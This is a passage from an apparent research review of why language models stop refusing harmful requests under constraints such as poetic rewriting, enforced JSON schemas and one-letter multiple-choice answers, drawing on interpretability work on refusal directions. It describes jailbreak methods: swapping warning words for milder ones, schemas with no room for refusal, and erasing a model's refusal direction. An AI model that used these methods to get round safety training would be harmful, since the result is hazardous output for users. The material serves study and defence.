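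The paper's text describes the effect as more uniform than its tables show. It says that every kind of model tested became less safe when requests were in verse, but the ASR of Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 2.27% to 0.60%, or from roughly 27 unsafe answers to 7, a drop that would rarely happen by chance. The paper also says that smaller models refuse more often than larger ones from the same developer, and suggests that they may be less able to work out what a poem is asking. The GPT-5 family fits this pattern, with an ASR in verse of 1.5% for the smallest model and 6.1% for the largest, but the smaller model had the higher ASR among OpenAI's open models (23.3% against 8.9%) and the two Qwen models (69.1% against 55.4%).

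Claude Haiku 4.5 may have recognized harm more accurately in the poems than in the prose, or it may have become more suspicious of unusual requests in general. Harmless poems would have helped distinguish these explanations, but all 1,200 prompts were harmful. Their absence also limits what can be concluded about the models that did badly, since verse may have made those models less likely to refuse requests of any kind.

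The grading is another source of doubt. The three graders were among the 25 models tested, and one of them, DeepSeek-R1, had also written the poems. They were instructed to count either practical help or willing engagement with a harmful request as unsafe, so some of the unsafe answers may have been of little use to anyone. To check the graders, five people labelled a sample of 600 answers, and Bisconti and colleagues report strong agreement. Differences between graders could change the size of the effect considerably, but grading error alone is unlikely to explain an increase of 35 points.

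Outsiders cannot check the poems because the researchers withheld them for safety. Schneier, in *Prompt Injection Through Poetry*, objected to that decision. Queiroz (2025), in *Adversarial versification in portuguese as a jailbreak operator in LLMs*, criticises the study for using models both to write the poems and to judge the answers, and notes that nobody had replicated it independently. Queiroz adds that it treats poetry as a single thing. Metre, rhyme, line breaks and metaphor all changed together, so the results can't show which mattered, or whether the models were just reacting to complicated and unfamiliar language.

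### Taking the poems apart

Some of the same researchers took up that question in May 2026. *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs* (Sorokoletova, Giarrusso et al., 2026) tested one open model, Qwen3-14B, with its written reasoning switched off. They used the same benchmark and rewriting method as in the earlier study, and people checked the graders' labels. The ASR was 10.4% in prose and 46.9% in verse, close to the earlier averages.

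They also published details of the rewriting that change how both studies should be read. The poems were on average 3.3 times as long as the prose. They instructed the rewriting model to disguise each request as well as put it into verse, and specified that the answers should not rhyme. The comparison is therefore between short, open requests and long, disguised ones in verse. The instruction about rhyme also confirms that these were not constrained writing tasks in the usual sense, because the models were supposed to reply in ordinary prose.

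To find out which features of the poems mattered, the researchers selected 30 pairs of prompts and edited them by hand or by rule, one poetic device at a time. They removed a device from poems that had drawn unsafe answers and added it to prose that the model had refused. The devices included alliteration, unusual word order, rhyme, metre, stanza form and figurative language. On average, changing one device altered the safety label in about 16% of cases.

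Removing rhyme from the poems moved 5 of 30 towards refusal, and adding rhyme to the prose turned 7 of 30 refusals into unsafe answers. After examining those seven, the researchers attributed the change to word substitutions rather than to rhyme itself. Making the lines rhyme had forced them to replace words that a model would normally treat as warning signs with milder ones, much as a writer might change "bread" to "dough" to rhyme with "slow".

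Sorokoletova and colleagues then tested vocabulary on its own. Moving explicit harmful terms from the prose into the poems consistently changed the safety labels, but swapping fairly neutral words did not. They conclude that unsafe answers come from accumulated stylistic irregularities combined with the loss of explicit vocabulary, and that no single poetic device is necessary or sufficient.

The evidence for vocabulary is better than the evidence for accumulation, which consists mainly of a few worked examples. In one, a prompt drew a refusal only after the researchers had removed nearly all its poetic features. By then the wording was also plain again, so it isn't clear how much the remaining irregularities contributed.

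The study also lacks a baseline for the 16% figure. The model answered each prompt only once, and some labels might have changed after any edit, even one unrelated to poetry. If random rewording changed one label in seven or eight, the individual devices would have had almost no effect. With only 30 pairs, 5 changes are compatible with a true rate from about 6% to 35%, so the study is also too small to rank the devices.

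The researchers set up their methods on a separate set of 20 matched pairs of poems and prose requests, which they labelled entirely by hand. On these, Qwen3-14B gave 7 unsafe answers to the poems and 6 to the prose. Twenty pairs are too few to contradict the main result, since a true rate of 47% would produce 7 or fewer unsafe answers about one time in five. But the prose drew almost as many unsafe answers as the verse, so writing a request as a poem does not automatically make it more likely to succeed.

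### What the attention patterns reveal

Sorokoletova and colleagues also asked whether Qwen3-14B's attention differed between poems and prose, and between safe and unsafe answers. While the model wrote the first 50 tokens of each answer, they recorded how much attention it gave to six kinds of material in the prompt, such as figurative language, harmful content and punctuation. They averaged these figures over three stages of writing and four groups of layers, which gave 72 numbers for each case (6 × 3 × 4).

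They then trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that separate two groups using a weighted sum of such numbers. One probe distinguished poems from prose with 98.5% accuracy on cases it had not seen. Two others classified answers as safe or unsafe, with 67.3% accuracy within the prose and 65.8% within the poems. Guessing would give about 50% for the prose and 53% for the poems. More complicated classifiers did no better on safety.

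The researchers take this to mean that the model recognises poems, and that it handles style largely separately from how it detects harm. Failing to notice the format is indeed unlikely to explain the unsafe answers. But the difference between 98.5% and 66% is less meaningful than it seems.

The formats may have been very easy to tell apart. Poems contain figurative language and line breaks, and the six categories measure attention to these features. Length alone could also have been enough. A model divides a fixed total of attention among all the positions in a text, so the average word of a 100-token poem tends to get less than the average word of a 30-token question. Because the researchers averaged attention over the words in each category, the probe could have distinguished many poems by their lower averages.

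The safety probes, however, did surprisingly badly. The recordings cover the first 50 tokens of the answer, by which time a refusal has usually begun, and a person reading those tokens would do far better than 66%. The model was writing the refusal, so the information must have been somewhere in it, but the 72 averages evidently leave most of it out. Sorokoletova and colleagues suggest that the relevant processing may happen outside attention, and in earlier work on a related model, internal activity just before an answer predicted refusal fairly well. The probes' poor results therefore do not show that the model failed to detect harm in the poems.

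### Form or wording

Changed wording is the most likely cause of much of the effect of verse on refusal. The seven cases with added rhyme and the vocabulary test both support this explanation. *Which Words a Model Fears* also supports it, reporting that a single milder synonym lowered refusals of harmful prose requests. A poem that replaces most of the words that signal harm might well lower refusals further. However, the answers in that experiment became only slightly more harmful, which is a reason for caution about any study that counts willing engagement as success.

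Verse would still matter, because rhyme, metre and metaphor all push a writer away from the obvious word. Its effect would come from the changed wording, so a prose request with the same substitutions should be about as risky. This could be tested with four versions of each request, in prose and in verse, each with the original and the milder vocabulary. In the bread example, the two missing versions would be a rhyme that uses the words "bread" and "rise", and a plain question about a flat loaf and a hot oven. Sorokoletova and colleagues tried something close to this on their 30 pairs, but they did not publish rates for the four combinations or match the prompts for length.

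When Xiao and colleagues added "write a poem to" to harmful requests or asked for answers in Shakespearean English, the ASR rose by an average of 10 and 29 points, respectively. The harmful phrase was unchanged, including its warning words, so wording cannot explain the rise. The comparison with the verse study is rough because the models, prompts and graders all differ. Even so, the two kinds of style seem to weaken refusal in different ways. Writing a request in verse can hide the words that a model has learned to refuse, whereas requiring a style for the answer can lead a model to comply even when those words are present.

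Verse requests are poor evidence for the form-over-meaning hypothesis because the models had no rule to follow in their answers, although commentators often cite these requests as an example of form impairing judgment. The models did have to interpret a long and indirect text, and that effort might have interfered with judging harm, but neither study of verse separates its effect from that of vocabulary. Requiring the answer to follow a particular style is a fairer test. The results for Shakespearean English fit the hypothesis, and the results for lists suggest that training matters more than the effort of following the rule.

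### Newer models

Developers have released many new models since the verse study. Taranda (2026) warned that the tested models may have changed in *Ar dzejoli var apiet MI drošības noteikumus. Ko tas mums īsti pasaka?*, an October opinion column in the Latvian magazine Ir. Taranda advised against concluding from the figures that a few rhymes can defeat any AI today.

A brief search found no test of the verse prompts on models from late 2026. The nearest equivalent is *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* (Galisai, Cifani and colleagues, April 2026), from the same laboratory. It reported an attack success rate (ASR) across 31 newer models of about 4% for plain requests and 55% for versions in other literary and scholarly styles.

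## Output formats that leave no room to refuse

Constrained decoding, which blocks every token that would break a required format, usually blocks the words of a refusal too. Developers use it when another program has to read the answer. Google's *Structured outputs*, a guide for developers who use its Gemini models, lists sorting text into fixed categories among the main uses. A shop that sorts thousands of reviews this way needs one label for each, and its database has no field for a written refusal.

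### How the software removes a refusal

For JSON output, the developer first writes a schema, which lists the fields an answer must contain and the values each may take. For other formats, the developer can write a grammar, a set of rules for building valid text. *JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) then describes a loop in which, before each token, the software uses the schema and the text so far to work out which tokens may come next, and sets the probability of every other token to zero.

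The remaining probabilities have to add up to 1, so the software rescales them. If A is the set of allowed tokens and p(t) is the probability the model gives to token t, the new probability of an allowed token is

p′(t) = p(t) / Σ p(a), summed over every a in A

Suppose the shop asks for the sentiment of a review that reads "It arrived on Tuesday." The model gives 80% to "cannot tell", 10% to "positive", 5% to "negative" and 5% to "neutral" (treating each label as one token). If the schema allows only the last three labels, dividing their probabilities by their total of 20% gives 50%, 25% and 25%. Software that always picks the most likely token will record the review as positive, and the database won't show that the model gave 80% to "cannot tell".

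The same arithmetic removes a refusal. If a model assigns 99% probability to the opening of a refusal and 1% to everything the schema allows, that 1% becomes 100%, even if the model was right to refuse. Researchers have shown that enforced formats can defeat a model's safety training. If the schema has a free-text field, the model can still write "I can't help with this" as the field's value. But it has to write the start of the data block first, and in some models safety training works mainly through the first few tokens.

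An unsafe answer under an enforced format is therefore poor evidence for the form-over-meaning hypothesis, because the software would have forced one even if the model had judged the request perfectly. A researcher with an open model could instead record the model's probability of refusing before the software blocks refusals, and compare it with the probability for the plain request.

Blocking tokens one at a time can also distort the choice among allowed answers. Suppose a schema allows only the verdicts "very good" and "bad". The model gives 60% to "very" as the first word and 10% to "bad". After "very", it would write "poor" 95% of the time and "good" 5% of the time, so its probability for "very good" is only 3%, compared with 10% for "bad". But the software compares only first words, so it picks "very" 86% of the time (0.6 / 0.7), and then "good" is the only word it allows. The model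 therefore usually reports "very good", even though its most likely verdict without the schema was "very poor".

*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) describes methods that try to correct this by rescaling the probabilities of complete valid answers. In the example, the model would then answer "bad" 77% of the time. The exact calculation is impractical for real schemas, so these methods approximate it. None of them would bring back a refusal that the schema excludes, because its probability would still be zero.

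### What formats do to correct answers

Most research on whether output formats impair a model's reasoning uses maths and logic problems, because correct answers are easier to count than sound judgments of harm. *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) began the debate by comparing models' answers to the same problems in free text and in data formats, using nine variants of each prompt. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 76% correctly in free text and 49% when the prompt specified a JSON schema. Llama 3 8B fell from 75% to 49%, while Gemini 1.5 Flash stayed at 89%.

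Claude 3 Haiku's score fell the most, from 87% to 23%, but about 60% of its JSON answers to these problems had parsing errors, which could account for nearly all of the drop. GPT-3.5 Turbo made almost no such errors, so its drop is better evidence that a format can interfere with reasoning.

One cause was the order of the fields. When asked to join the last letters of names, GPT-3.5 Turbo in JSON mode always wrote its answer before its reasoning, so it could not use the reasoning to find the answer. On classification tasks, where the model only had to choose a label, JSON mode did about as well as free text and sometimes better. Tam and colleagues suggest that a short list of permitted answers prevents some mistakes.

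Kurt objected in *Say What You Mean* that the prompts for the two conditions were too different to compare. One prompt for enforced JSON told the model to "use the tool" without naming a tool, listing the fields or mentioning JSON. Kurt reran three of the tasks on Llama 3 8B with better-matched prompts, and enforcement raised accuracy slightly, from 77% to 78%, from 73% to 77% and from 41% to 44%. Kurt works for .txt, a company that promotes structured generation, but Geng and colleagues got similar results with Llama 3.1 8B and four constrained-decoding programs. Accuracy on GSM8K was 80.1% without enforcement and between 81.6% and 83.8% with it. But they used Kurt's prompts, so their experiment doesn't show how enforcement affects accuracy with other prompts.

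A developer who wants JSON usually both asks for it in the prompt and enforces it, and either step could lower accuracy. Lee and colleagues separated the two by running the same prompt with and without enforcement. They tested 72 combinations of six open models, three sets of problems and four formats. The format had a statistically significant effect in 39 of these, and in 36 of those 39 the effect appeared even without enforcement. Asking for the format lowered accuracy by 3.9 percentage points on average, and enforcing it lowered accuracy by another 1.6. Enforcement raised the share of validly formatted answers from 56% to 92% but hardly changed how many were correct.

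Most of the newer closed models tested lost little or no accuracy. GPT-5.4-nano was an exception. It did well with enforced JSON, but its maths accuracy fell by 59 points when the software enforced XML, another data format. In the answer field it wrote placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" instead of a solution. These placeholders satisfied the format without answering the question, and they appeared only when the format was enforced.

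*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), from November, reaches the opposite conclusion about the source of the loss. Across three models, asking for JSON changed accuracy by between −5.7 and +3.4 points, while enforcing it lowered accuracy by 1.2 points on Qwen3-8B, 4.4 on gpt-oss-20b (a noisy estimate) and 25.3 on Llama 3.1 8B. Lee and colleagues also tested Qwen3-8B and found a similarly small effect, with enforcement adding about 2 points to the loss. Most of the disagreement comes from Llama 3.1 8B, which they did not test.

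But Llama 3.1 8B is also the model that improved under enforcement in Geng and colleagues' tests. *When Correct Isn't Usable* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) reports another large loss for it, from 77% correct on GSM8K in free text to 52% under enforced JSON. Two other models of similar size fell from 80% to 15% and from 85% to 33%. The prompts probably explain much of the difference between the two studies. Geng and colleagues' prompts described the JSON layout, whereas Galeone and colleagues, who were comparing enforcement with their own prompt-writing system, left the layout entirely to the software. Lee and colleagues had excluded that arrangement from their study because it produced incoherent text. So enforcement seems to do the most damage when the prompt doesn't describe the required layout.

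In *Capacity, Not Format*, Fan (2026) proposes that a required format lowers accuracy more in models with less spare capacity. On 100 hard maths problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 stayed at 89% when asked for JSON with a long list of fields, but Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 89% to 53%. Haiku scored 81% when a control prompt asked for the same detailed analysis in ordinary prose, so the length of the instructions explains only a small part of the fall. Much of the rest came from answers cut off by a length limit. GPT-4o-mini, an older model, lost 28 points even with a limit four times as long.

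This explanation resembles the form-over-meaning hypothesis because it assumes that the format and the problem compete for the same resources. But Sonnet and Haiku scored almost the same in free text, so the only evidence that they differ in spare capacity is the result that this difference is supposed to explain. The schema may matter just as much, because Lee and colleagues found no loss for Haiku 4.5 with simpler schemas.

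GPT-4o-mini did worst when Fan forced it to answer through a function call, a message in a fixed format that another program carries out. Its accuracy fell from 60% to 10%, and its answers were less than half as long. The model filled in the fields without working through the problem first. GPT-3.5 Turbo also wrote its answers before its reasons. Both cases suggest that much of the loss in accuracy comes from the format making the model commit to an answer too early.

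### Valid answers with the wrong content

In *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (September 2026), Chavan checked separately whether answers fitted the schema and whether their content was right. Chavan gave five small models 14 tasks, such as extracting the details from a receipt, first without enforcing the schema and then with two constrained-decoding programs. Under both programs, every answer fitted its schema. The table gives percentages, with results for the better program in the last column.

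| Model (billions of parameters) | Fits schema, not enforced | Content score, not enforced | Content score, enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 (0.6) | 92.9 | 87.1 | 94.3 |
| Llama 3.2 (1) | 78.6 | 77.1 | 98.6 |
| Llama 3.2 (3) | 78.6 | 77.7 | 99.1 |
| Phi-4-mini (3.8) | 92.9 | 92.9 | 100 |
| Qwen3 (4) | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Enforcement also mostly improved the content. Two models had written a price as text when the schema required a number, and once the software blocked the text, they gave the correct number. With only 14 tasks, one failure lowers a model's score by about 7 points, so small differences between the models mean little.

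The remaining errors were errors of understanding. One task required two function calls, a web search and an email. The smallest Qwen3 model made only the search, with or without enforcement, and its answer was valid because the schema required at least one call. The smallest Llama model made both calls under enforcement and received full marks, but the body of its email read "1. 2. 3. 4. 5." Scoring required only that the email have a body, regardless of its content, so the figures in the last column are somewhat inflated.

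A schema check would pass that email, just as it would pass a "positive" label for the review about Tuesday. It would also pass harmful content in the right fields. These studies show how formats affect reasoning in general, but none of them measured refusal, so they don't show how formats affect judgments of harm.

### Giving the model a way to decline

The simplest remedy is to include a refusal among the allowed answers. If the shop adds "cannot tell" as a fourth label, the allowed probabilities already add up to 100%, so the division leaves the model's 80% unchanged. For longer answers, a schema can offer two branches, one for the requested fields and one for a refusal with a short reason.

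OpenAI's developer guide *Structured outputs* supports such alternatives within a field, but not at the top level of a schema. Developers can also allow an empty value where there may be no proper answer. The guide advises them to tell the model what to return when the input doesn't suit the task, because otherwise the model will try to fill in the schema and may invent content.

The position of the field for declining matters. OpenAI's models write fields in the order of the schema, but according to Anthropic's *Structured outputs*, Claude writes all the required fields before any optional ones. If the field for declining is optional, Claude reaches it only after writing every required field. A developer can avoid this by making the field required and putting it first.

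Both companies also let a refusal bypass the developer's schema. OpenAI's 2024 announcement of the feature, *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API*, stated that the model could still refuse an unsafe request. The refusal arrives in a separate part of the response that a program can detect. Anthropic gives a refusal precedence over the schema and marks the response as a refusal.

According to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, the response carries the same mark when one of the company's separate filters stops an answer partway through. Anthropic warns developers that refusals count as successful responses, so a system that watches only for errors will miss them. All this describes how the services should behave. Showing how often the model still refuses would require testing the same requests with and without a schema. Developers who run an open model with their own constrained-decoding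 software don't have this bypass unless they build it. Without it, the model can refuse only if the schema permits a refusal.

Another remedy is to let the model reason freely before the format is enforced. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) do this within one answer in *Thinking Before Constraining*, leaving the model unconstrained until it writes a trigger token that switches enforcement on. Lee and colleagues had the model answer in plain text, then convert its answer to the required format in a second step. This significantly improved accuracy in 42 of their 72 comparisons and worsened it in 2. Letting the model first think in a hidden scratchpad improved accuracy in 43 comparisons but worsened it in 11. In Fan's tests, formatting the answer afterwards recovered 80% of Haiku's loss and 87% of GPT-4o-mini's.

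In Anthropic's service, the schema constrains Claude's final answer but not its thinking. Developers should not try to reproduce this separation by adding a field for step-by-step reasoning, because Claude may refuse a request for its reasoning. Anthropic recommends asking for a short explanation instead.

Free reasoning might help a model judge harm too, as it did when researchers split harmful requests into fragments, but it can't replace the refusal branch. A model may conclude that it should decline and then have to answer in a schema that accepts only three labels. The two-step method has the same weakness. The first step may produce a good refusal, but if the schema has no branch for it, the second step will have to make up data instead.

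A third safeguard is to review the schema and the finished output together. The names and descriptions in a schema are part of what the developer or user is asking for, so a reviewer who sees only the values may miss the request. For example, the answer "yes" is unclear without the field name "wants_gift_wrap". The reviewer also needs the output to see what the model supplied. A search found no published test of whether this joint review helps.

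## Whether the model misses the harm or recognises it and continues

When a model gives an unsafe answer to a constrained request, the answer alone doesn't show whether the model missed the harm or recognised it and continued. Researchers with access to the model's internal activity can look for the difference, which matters because the two failures need different remedies.

The model may never represent the request as harmful. It may represent the harm without this triggering a refusal. Or it may represent the harm and start moving towards a refusal, which the task then outweighs.

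| Explanation | Expected signals inside the model | Remedy it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Harm missed | Weak harm signal, weak refusal signal | Have the model work out the meaning before it writes |
| Refusal not triggered | Strong harm signal, weak refusal signal | Train the model to connect the harm it recognises with refusal |
| Refusal outweighed | Both signals strong at some point, but the model complies | Change the balance between following the rule and declining |

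If the form-over-meaning hypothesis is literally true, the model misses the harm. If competing objectives are the cause, the model should recognise the harm and have some tendency to refuse, but another objective should outweigh it. If the cause is a gap in training, the model may not understand harmful text in an unfamiliar form, or it may understand the text but not have learned to refuse it.

### Reading and changing internal activity

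At each layer and position, a model computes a list of numbers called activations, often thousands of them. A researcher can record the activations for harmful and harmless requests and train a probe to tell the two groups apart. If the probe also works on new requests, the activations contain information that separates the groups.

The probe may be using information that isn't about harm, just as the probe that recognised poems may have relied on their length. Even if a probe has learned to detect harm, the information it uses may not affect whether the model refuses.

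Interventions such as activation patching change a model's activations while it runs. If strengthening a pattern of activity makes the model refuse harmless requests, and removing it stops the model refusing harmful ones, the pattern affects refusal and is not just a by-product of it. Interventions can still mislead, for example when a researcher pushes activations beyond their natural range.

### One refusal direction, then several

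The best-known intervention on refusal comes from Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they averaged the activations for 128 harmful instructions and for 128 harmless ones, then subtracted:

refusal direction = average for harmful instructions − average for harmless instructions

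Suppose activations had only two numbers, and the averages were (5, 2) for harmful instructions and (1, 2) for harmless ones. The direction would be the difference, (4, 0), so only the first number separates the groups. Adding the direction to the activations of a typical harmless instruction turns them into those of a typical harmful one. Erasing the direction sets the first number to zero for every instruction, so the model can no longer use that number.

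Erasing the direction largely stopped the models from refusing harmful instructions, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. With the direction added, Gemma 7B refused to list the health benefits of yoga because the information could be "dangerous and potentially harmful".

Later work found more variety. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 groups of requests. Some groups raised safety problems, while others lacked necessary information, asked for something the model couldn't do, or treated it as a person. They compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two identical directions and 0 for two at right angles. Most pairs scored between 0.4 and 0.6, and a few were close to 0.

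Adding any of the 11 refusal directions had much the same effect on how often models refused, for both harmful and harmless requests. The choice of direction mainly changed how they refused, such as by citing a policy or asking for missing details. Erasing the safety direction removed most safety refusals, but models still declined roughly 30% to 50% of the requests in the groups unrelated to safety. A weak reading on one refusal direction therefore doesn't prove that a model is about to comply, because it might still refuse for another reason, such as a review being too vague to classify.

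### Separating harm from refusal

Arditi and colleagues compared harmful instructions, which their models nearly always refused, with harmless ones, which the models nearly always answered. The direction they found could therefore represent harm, refusal or a mixture of the two. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) separated harm from refusal in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* by using harmful instructions that a model accepted and harmless ones that it refused.

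Researchers recorded activations at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after the markers that end the user's turn. At the end of the instruction, the activations grouped by harmfulness, even when the model accepted a harmful instruction or refused a harmless one. At the end of the prompt, they grouped by whether the model accepted or refused, so activations for accepted harmful instructions resembled those for accepted harmless ones. The models seem to encode harm by the end of the instruction and form a refusal over the next few tokens.

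Zhao and colleagues then computed a harm direction from the activations at the end of the instruction. In Llama 2, its cosine similarity with the refusal direction was only about 0.1. Adding either direction made models refuse harmless instructions, so refusals alone couldn't show that the two directions had different meanings. The researchers therefore followed each instruction with a question about whether it could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" or "No". For a harmless instruction, such as how to make a cake, the model answered "No". Adding the harm direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

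This is good evidence that the harm direction affects the model's judgment, since a push towards refusing would not by itself produce a word like "Certainly". It is weaker evidence that the refusal direction does not affect that judgment. A reader of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* on the forum LessWrong objected that replying "No" is different from declining to answer, and Zhao and colleagues agreed that the refusal direction may work at a shallow level, by eliciting words of refusal. In an example from their conference slides, adding the refusal direction changed a correct "Certainly" about a dangerous request to "No". If the direction promotes "No" whatever the right reply is, an unchanged "No" about the cake is little evidence of what the model judged.

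In these measurements, jailbreak prompts generally suppressed the refusal signal, but the harm signal stayed strong for some of them. Those cases are consistent with a model recognising the harm without this triggering a refusal. Further training that made models accept harmful instructions also had little effect on the harm signal, so a model can stop refusing and still represent harm much as before.

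*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* introduces Latent Guard, a detector that classifies a request by whether the model's activations are closer to those for typical harmful or typical harmless instructions. On persuasive prompts that had got past Qwen2, it was 75% accurate, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to detect unsafe content. Qwen2 may have missed the harm in the remaining quarter, or the detector may have missed Qwen2's signal of it, since the paper also reports that the harm direction varies with the type of risk.

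### When the harm signal is weak

Other kinds of prompt do weaken the harm signal. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured the harm and refusal signals in Llama 3.1 8B for three kinds of successful jailbreak. Role-play prompts left the harm signal strong and the refusal signal weak, which fits an untriggered refusal. Requests presented as code to complete weakened both signals, which fits missed harm. Requests that another model had reworded weakened the harm signal but activated the refusal signal. This combination doesn't fit any of the three explanations or the paper's summary that successful attacks suppress the refusal direction while the model reads the prompt.

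Once the model was writing its answer, the harm signal returned strongly for role-play and rewording, and moderately for code. Chua and colleagues conclude that the model recognises harmful content while producing it. But their method made the signal likely to return, because they defined the harm direction for this stage by comparing harmful answers with harmless ones, and they measured each group at the token where its signal peaked. The activations evidently reflect what the text is about, but a model could represent that subject without judging it.

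The researchers also tried to fix this by training models so that the two signals would rise together. In Llama 3.1 8B, the attack success rate (ASR) fell from 47% to 6% for reworded requests, but only from 35% to 29% for code. The smaller fall for code makes sense if the code requests produced little harm signal to connect to a refusal. But ordinary training on the same refusals, without the coupling, lowered the ASR for reworded requests even further, to 4.7%, so most of that fall doesn't depend on the coupling. The coupling clearly helped with over-refusal, since the coupled model refused 3.5% of XSTest's harmless questions, compared with 23.9% for the model with ordinary training.

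Requests in other languages offer a useful comparison with constrained writing tasks because a model may understand some languages much better than others. In *Minionese*, Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) translated 385 harmful requests and matched harmless ones, and trained probes to tell them apart in three models. In languages with a moderate amount of training data, such as Turkish and Hindi, the probes worked well even under conditions where unsafe answers were common. In Yoruba and Zulu, they performed close to chance in the late layers. The models therefore seem to have recognised harm without refusing in the languages with more training data, and missed it in Yoruba and Zulu.

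However, the evidence that the model recognises the harm is only moderate. The harmless versions replaced the harmful phrases, so a probe could have succeeded by detecting particular words. Ifebi and colleagues also classified the failures layer by layer and found that most were mixed, with both signals too weak.

### The refusal cliff

With reasoning models, researchers can follow a refusal signal over a longer stretch of text. In *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) trained a probe to predict from a model's activations whether it would refuse, then applied the probe throughout the model's written reasoning. They call the predicted probability of refusal the refusal score.

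In several models with weak safety training, the score rose as the model reasoned about a harmful request, then levelled off about as high as in safer models. It then dropped sharply over the last few tokens before the answer, where a fixed marker closes the reasoning. Safer models, such as Qwen3-Thinking, had little or no drop.

To find the cause, the researchers examined attention heads, the units that make up an attention layer. A small number of heads lowered the refusal score at the closing marker. Disabling the 3% of heads that lowered it most brought the attack success rate below 10%. Two of the models, both trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, had started at 31% and 32% on plain harmful requests.

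This intervention is better evidence than the probe alone that the heads suppress refusal. Yin and colleagues caution that disabling heads can disturb other abilities and that the rest of a model may compensate for the loss. Their main results for this experiment cover only harmful requests, so they don't show whether the altered models refused harmless requests more often.

The researchers interpret the high score during reasoning as an intention to refuse, which would make the cliff an outweighed refusal. But the probe's examples of refusal all involved harmful requests, while its other examples were ordinary conversations. A high score might therefore just mean that the model had recognised the harm, and the cliff would then be an untriggered refusal. A probe also trained on accepted harmful requests and refused harmless ones, like those Zhao and colleagues used, could help separate the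 two readings.

Either way, the models seem to have needed only a small correction. Training on the 700 examples with the largest drops reduced the ASR on plain requests to 3–5%, and training on the full set of about 40,000 reduced it to 1–2.5%.

When Yin and colleagues cut the models' reasoning short, the cliff was smaller and the models refused more often. OpenAI's gpt-oss models, by contrast, became safer with more reasoning when a harmful request was split into fragments. The two results are compatible because more reasoning can help a model work out a hidden aim, but may not help much once the model has recognised the harm.

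Attention is probably only part of the mechanism. Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Localizing Safety Alignment*, copied parts of two safety-trained models into matching models without that training. Copying the neuron layers restored at least 2.7 times as many refusals as copying the attention layers. This could be why attention patterns predicted refusal so poorly in the study of harmful requests in verse.

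### Different jailbreaks, different features

In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025) tested whether a probe trained on some kinds of jailbreak works on the rest, as it should if every kind weakens the same signal in the same way. Their dataset had 10,800 jailbreak attempts made with 35 methods, and they trained probes to predict from the activations at the end of the prompt whether an attempt would succeed. For methods included in the training, the probes were more than 80% accurate in three of the five models and at least 70% accurate in the other two.

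The probes were much less reliable on methods they had not been trained on, and often did worse than guessing. The exception was a Mistral model without explicit safety training. Kirch and colleagues conclude that different methods exploit different features of a prompt, though they accept that their probes may have been too simple to find a shared feature.

The researchers also used the probes to guide interventions. Without intervention, the models complied with an average of 21.0% of plain harmful requests. An intervention guided by a linear probe reduced this to 15.2%, and one guided by a small neural network, which can respond to combinations of activations, reduced it to 4.8%. They infer that some relevant features are non-linear, so no single direction could capture them.

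Part of that difference may come from the intervention method. The linear version moved all activations by the same amount in the same direction, while the other adjusted each position separately over several steps. Still, the weak transfer between methods is a good reason not to assume that results from one kind of prompt apply to another, and few of these studies tested constrained writing tasks.

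### When the answer must be a single letter

In the closest experiment, *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B on 3,668 questions that test hazardous knowledge of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. They asked the questions both in open form and as multiple-choice questions with an instruction to reply with only a letter. The models almost never refused the multiple-choice version, even when they had refused the open version most of the time.

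The researchers then tested the list of options separately from the instruction about letters. They took questions that Llama usually refused in the open form and measured the probability that its reply would begin with "I", its usual first word in a refusal. This probability was about 0.5 with the options alone and about 0.05 with the instruction added. The instruction therefore accounts for most of the effect here, whereas Chen and colleagues could not isolate a cause in their earlier study of multiple-choice questions.

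The refusal signal hardly appeared in Llama's activations when questions were in the one-letter form. At the layer where the refusal direction was clearest, the activations for often-refused questions had a cosine similarity with it of about 0.035 in the one-letter form, compared with 0.11 to 0.12 in the open form. Harmless questions scored about 0.03. The correct letter became likely in layers 15 to 18 of the model's 32, whereas a refusal of an open question built up gradually from layer 11. This is evidence against an outweighed refusal, which should produce a refusal signal before the correct letter becomes likely.

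Epifantsev and colleagues argue that choosing a letter competes with forming a refusal. When they disabled the ten attention heads that contributed most to the letters, the probability of the correct letter fell from 0.77 to about 0.65, and the probability of the refusal word rose from less than 0.01 to about 0.05. Disabling random heads had little effect. The competition seems real in Llama, but these heads explain only a small part of the missing refusals. When the researchers repeated the test on Qwen, the refusal word did not reappear.

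Llama was about as accurate on the questions it usually refused as on the others, so it must have processed their meaning. The experiment measured only the refusal direction, so it doesn't show whether Llama represented that meaning as harmful. The best explanation seems to be that the questions didn't trigger a refusal, but Llama may instead have missed the harm.

### Which explanation fits which task

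No study has measured both signals across the main kinds of constrained task, so much of this classification is inference.

| Task | Best-fitting explanation | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Required words | Unknown | No experiment has measured harm in the answers |
| Acrostic puzzle | Harm missed at first, then refusal outweighed | Internal evidence from one request to one model |
| Completion | Refusal not triggered | Inference from answers that someone else had started |
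| Translating, summarising or correcting | Refusal not triggered | Inference from refusal rates for the same documents |
| Required style | Refusal not triggered | Inference from the effects of further training |
| One-letter answer | Refusal not triggered | Measured refusal signal, inferred harm signal |
| Enforced data format | None of the three | The software blocks the refusal |

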